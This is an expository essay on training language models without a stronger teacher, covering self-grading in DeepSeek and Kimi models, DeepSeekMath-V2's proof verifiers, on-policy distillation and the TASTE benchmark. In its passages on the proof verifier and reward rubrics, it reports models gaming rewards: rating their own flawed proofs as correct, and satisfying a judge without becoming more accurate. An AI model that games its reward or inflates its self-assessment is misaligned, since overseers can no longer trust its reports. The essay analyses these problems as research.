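The resulting models are far from usable assistants. They have fewer than 25 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and can't hold a conversation because they have never learned a language. Self-Instruct could turn GPT-3 into an instruction follower with 175 examples because GPT-3 had already learned English and a great deal about the world. The same method would have no such knowledge to draw on in these models.

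## What developers report about training with and without a stronger model

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers could have used a stronger model, but whoever trains the most capable model at a given time has no stronger one to use. Some model has to be the first to reach each new level of ability, so progress without a stronger teacher must be possible. This doesn't show that the model taught itself, because it may have learned from people, from programs that check answers, or from older models that were weaker overall but better at a particular task.

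Several detailed reports on this kind of training come from Chinese companies that weren't in the lead. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 solved 65.8% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72.7%. A company in that position could choose to learn from a stronger model, so its report is weaker evidence about what is possible without one than a report from the leading laboratory would be.

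### Models that grade their own answers

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that graded its own answers during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers used simple rules or test cases for tasks that a program can check. For other tasks, developers have usually trained a separate reward model on human comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. DeepSeek instead had the model in training assess these answers with a rubric, and reinforcement learning improved its grading along with its writing. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, by contrast, the judge had no further training in grading after the seed examples and improved only as a side effect.

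The researchers write that a "minimal set of diverse human annotations" was enough. In their account of the method, they don't say how many annotations they used or whether people or models wrote the rubrics. They call the performance superior without giving figures, so the reader can't tell how much of the finished model's quality came from self-grading.

Moonshot reports that Kimi K2 learned to judge answers from public and in-house preference datasets before reinforcement learning. It then wrote several answers to each open-ended prompt and compared them two at a time, using three kinds of rubric. One set out the assistant's basic values, another was meant to stop the model from gaming the reward, and human annotators wrote the third for particular kinds of instruction.

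During the same training, K2 also worked on tasks with checkable results, and Moonshot used these attempts to keep updating the judge. If K2 as judge prefers a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, the mistake can be detected by comparison with the known answer. Moonshot's researchers believe that judgment improved in this way carries over to essays and advice. That may be true for spotting faults in reasoning, but checking mathematics answers can't show that the judge favors long or flattering essays. The rubrics against reward gaming would have to address that bias.

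The rest of K2's training used a lot of help from people and other models. People annotated data for the fine-tuning stage. Moonshot's earlier K1.5 and several in-house specialist models generated candidate answers, which people or language models then filtered. Reinforcement learning used questions annotated by experts and unit tests written by people. The public preference datasets may also contain labels from stronger models.

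K2 did well on the kind of task that self-grading was meant to improve. It had a win rate of 85.0% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, compared with 68.5% for Claude Opus 4, and came fifth overall in a public ranking based on users' votes. But the fine-tuning data or the pretraining could explain these results equally well, and the description of self-grading includes no comparison with a version of K2 trained without it. Moonshot has since released a larger model with what *Kimi K3* (2026) calls "refined training and data recipes", so its current method may be different.

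The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an earlier, simpler version in which the model voted on answers that no program could check, following written principles as in Constitutional AI. The researchers report "notable alignment effects" on subjective evaluations but give no numbers in that passage. This is evidence that a large developer found self-feedback useful enough to keep, since developers have little reason to pay for a step that does nothing. They could still be wrong about how much it helped, and checking would require repeating an expensive training stage without it.

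### Finding the flaws in a proof

The most informative case is a model for writing mathematical proofs. A proof in ordinary language has no final answer to compare with a key, and a program can't easily check it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had people teach the model to check proofs, then gradually reduced the human role.

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from online archives of mathematics contests and had one of its earlier models write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to complete proofs, 0.5 to sound proofs with minor errors, and 0 to fatally flawed ones. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to list a proof's flaws and predict the mathematicians' score.

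This left a loophole, because a verifier could predict the right score for a bad proof while reporting errors that didn't exist. The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used those scores to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors were real. When they added its assessment to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier measured this improvement, so some of it may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly without becoming more accurate.

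The proof writer started from the verifier's checkpoint. It had to write a proof, then assess it by the same standards, and it earned a reward for both. If its output is in the required format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,m\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)$$

- $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof.
- $s'$ is the score the writer gives its own proof.
- $m$ is the quality of the writer's self-assessment, from 0 to 1.

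A proof-writing model gets a reward of 0 if it produces a fatally flawed proof and rates it perfect, but 0.24 if it identifies the flaw and scores the proof 0. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1. Before the researchers added this reward, the model tended to rate its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find mistakes. This is a risk for self-rewarding in general, since the same model can grade strictly as a dedicated judge and leniently when it has just written the answer.

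As the proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became harder to spot. Song and colleagues found that self-improvement stalls once the judge accepts nearly everything. Shao and colleagues try to prevent this by using more computing power to label proofs than the verifier normally uses. They run the verifier many times on each new proof and use meta-verification to check whether the errors it reports are real. The proof gets the lowest score supported by enough confirmed analyses, or a 1 if no analysis finds a real problem. They discard unclear cases or send them to mathematicians.

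Suppose the verifier detects a subtle gap in 10% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 will detect it. Training on the resulting label can teach the verifier to detect such gaps more often in a single attempt. The gain comes from extra computation, as in the example of factoring 8,633. But more attempts won't catch a kind of error that the verifier never detects.

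This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But by then both judges had already been trained on human scores, and the earlier DeepSeek models they started from had also been fine-tuned.

The final model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a national school competition, but the scores came from its own verifier, which it had been trained to satisfy, so they may be biased in its favour. Its results on real competitions are better evidence because mathematicians graded them. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. For these results, it wrote at least 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one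 64 times and revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds. It had no outside judge during this search, so its self-assessment was evidently good enough to pick out correct proofs.

Shao and colleagues compare the finished model with other companies' models, but they don't report a version trained without the mathematicians' scores. Such a version would directly test whether self-verification can start on its own. Their pipeline includes no teacher from outside DeepSeek, so the method seems to have needed people, at least at the beginning, but not a stronger model.

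### Building a teacher from the student's own checkpoint

A developer with no stronger model to learn from can train its own models to be stronger in particular areas, then use them as teachers. For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists, each by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in an area such as mathematics or coding. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them. This step replaced the mixed reinforcement learning used for its previous model. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same approach with six specialists and no other reward during the imitation stage.

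The technique is on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answer instead of copying the teacher's, and the teacher indicates at each token how likely it would have been to continue in the same way. In the simplest version, the reward for token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to that token after the same preceding text. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is about −1.6, and training makes the token less likely. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore brings 1,000 pieces of feedback, while an answer key brings one.

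Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared this with reinforcement learning on the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They fine-tuned the base model on a broad set of examples, then trained three specialists from that checkpoint. These are average scores in each area, with the last column showing how much of the specialists' gain a single model achieved:

| | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Share of the gain |
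|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Three separate specialists | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on all three areas | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 82% |
| On-policy distillation from the specialists | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

So a single model achieved most of the gain without a teacher, and the specialists added only 0.2 to 1.6 points in each area. But the student approached the specialists' level after about 25,000 examples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each area to come close. The student's counts cover only distillation, not the earlier training of the specialists, so the total saving is smaller or possibly zero.

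The table also shows how a teacher can make training more efficient without being necessary. Reinforcement learning raised the specialists' software engineering score from 35.8 to 51.2 without a more capable model to imitate. The student could have been trained the same way, and a version of it was. A developer's choice to distil because it is cheaper therefore doesn't show whether the slower method would have worked.

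In some cases, the slower route of learning without a stronger teacher probably wouldn't work with any reasonable amount of compute. If a small model solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 94% chance of containing no correct solution to reinforce. A stronger teacher can show the student steps it would almost never have found. A larger model may solve the same problem often enough to learn from its own attempts, so small models may depend on teachers more than large ones do. A study that finds distillation better than reinforcement learning for a small model therefore doesn't show that the largest models need a teacher too.

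The specialists fit the definition of a stronger teacher, because each is more capable than the student in its own area. But the ability they gained beyond the shared checkpoint came from reinforcement learning with answer keys, unit tests or rubrics. The same was true when Ma and colleagues applied the method to Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash. The student matched or beat its teachers on five of seven tests, so the teachers' performance doesn't seem to have been a strict limit on the student's, although most of the margins were under one point.

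A stronger model from another company might not have done better. Ma and colleagues found that the teacher and student needed to come from the same checkpoint for training to stay stable. If the two write very differently, the teacher has to comment on text it would never have produced. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a teacher with further post-training helped its student even on problems the teacher couldn't solve, while a teacher made with the same recipe as the student didn't help even on problems it always solved. The student can't have been learning correct solutions in the first case, so it presumably learned something more general about how to work through a problem. Being more accurate than the student was evidently not enough to make a model a good teacher.

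### What the base model had already read

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the fullest statement about whether other models' output went into pretraining. Its model learned to reason through reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3's base model. The researchers state that they trained this base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. They also acknowledge that the text included a lot of mathematics and code, and so a significant amount of worked reasoning. For tasks other than reasoning, R1 reused fine-tuning data from DeepSeek-V3.

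If that account is complete, DeepSeek didn't deliberately distil another model during pretraining. Accidental distillation is still possible, because people had been posting chatbots' answers online for two years by the time V3 came out. For V4, DeepSeek filtered out mass-produced, automatically generated web pages because it was concerned that training on them would make the model worse. This kind of filter catches spam more easily than a good chatbot answer that someone copied into a forum.

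Outsiders can't check these reports without the training data, which companies have reasons to keep private. Training on a rival's outputs may break the rival's terms of service, and the details of a data mixture are valuable. A report that doesn't mention a stronger teacher is therefore only weak evidence that the developer didn't use one. A specific denial like R1's is better evidence, but readers still have to trust the developer.

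### Judging research proposals

The leading laboratories will increasingly want to train models on work, such as research, that has neither an answer key nor a stronger model to judge it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring the proposals for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on 53% of pairs of proposals, about what guessing would give. After the discussions, agreement was 68% among judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident.

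To get clearer cases, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores put these pairs in the same order an estimated 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the order matched 83% of the time.

Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, choosing the preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs, while the lowest-scoring model did so in about 41%. With so few pairs, each result could be off by about ten points, so even Fable 5 was only just above chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance, although both were among the best models at long practical tasks. A developer would have gained little by using either as a stronger teacher for this kind of judgment.

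An inaccurate judge can still be useful if its errors cancel out, as PaLM 2 XS's apparently did on summaries. The models' errors on research proposals look less harmless. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points, though averaging over both orders can largely correct this. The models also put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on proposals written for the same question rose by 17 points. Training on such verdicts would probably teach a model to stick closely to the question rather than to propose better research.

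Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some but not others. Baig and colleagues concluded from the models' explanations that the models often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as learning which techniques a particular researcher liked.

The one hopeful sign for self-improvement was that Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length. If that difference is real, the model could learn to reach its more careful verdicts with less reasoning, much as DeepSeek's verifier learned from its own repeated analyses. But chance could produce a 12-point difference here, and no other model improved in both formats the researchers tried.

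A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to give their first scores on five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. The benchmark may therefore measure how well models predict experts' quick impressions, and a more careful panel might have chosen differently. Ye and Benton's experiment on research plans has a related weakness, because the stronger Claude model's grades could rise even if experienced researchers would not consider the plans any better.
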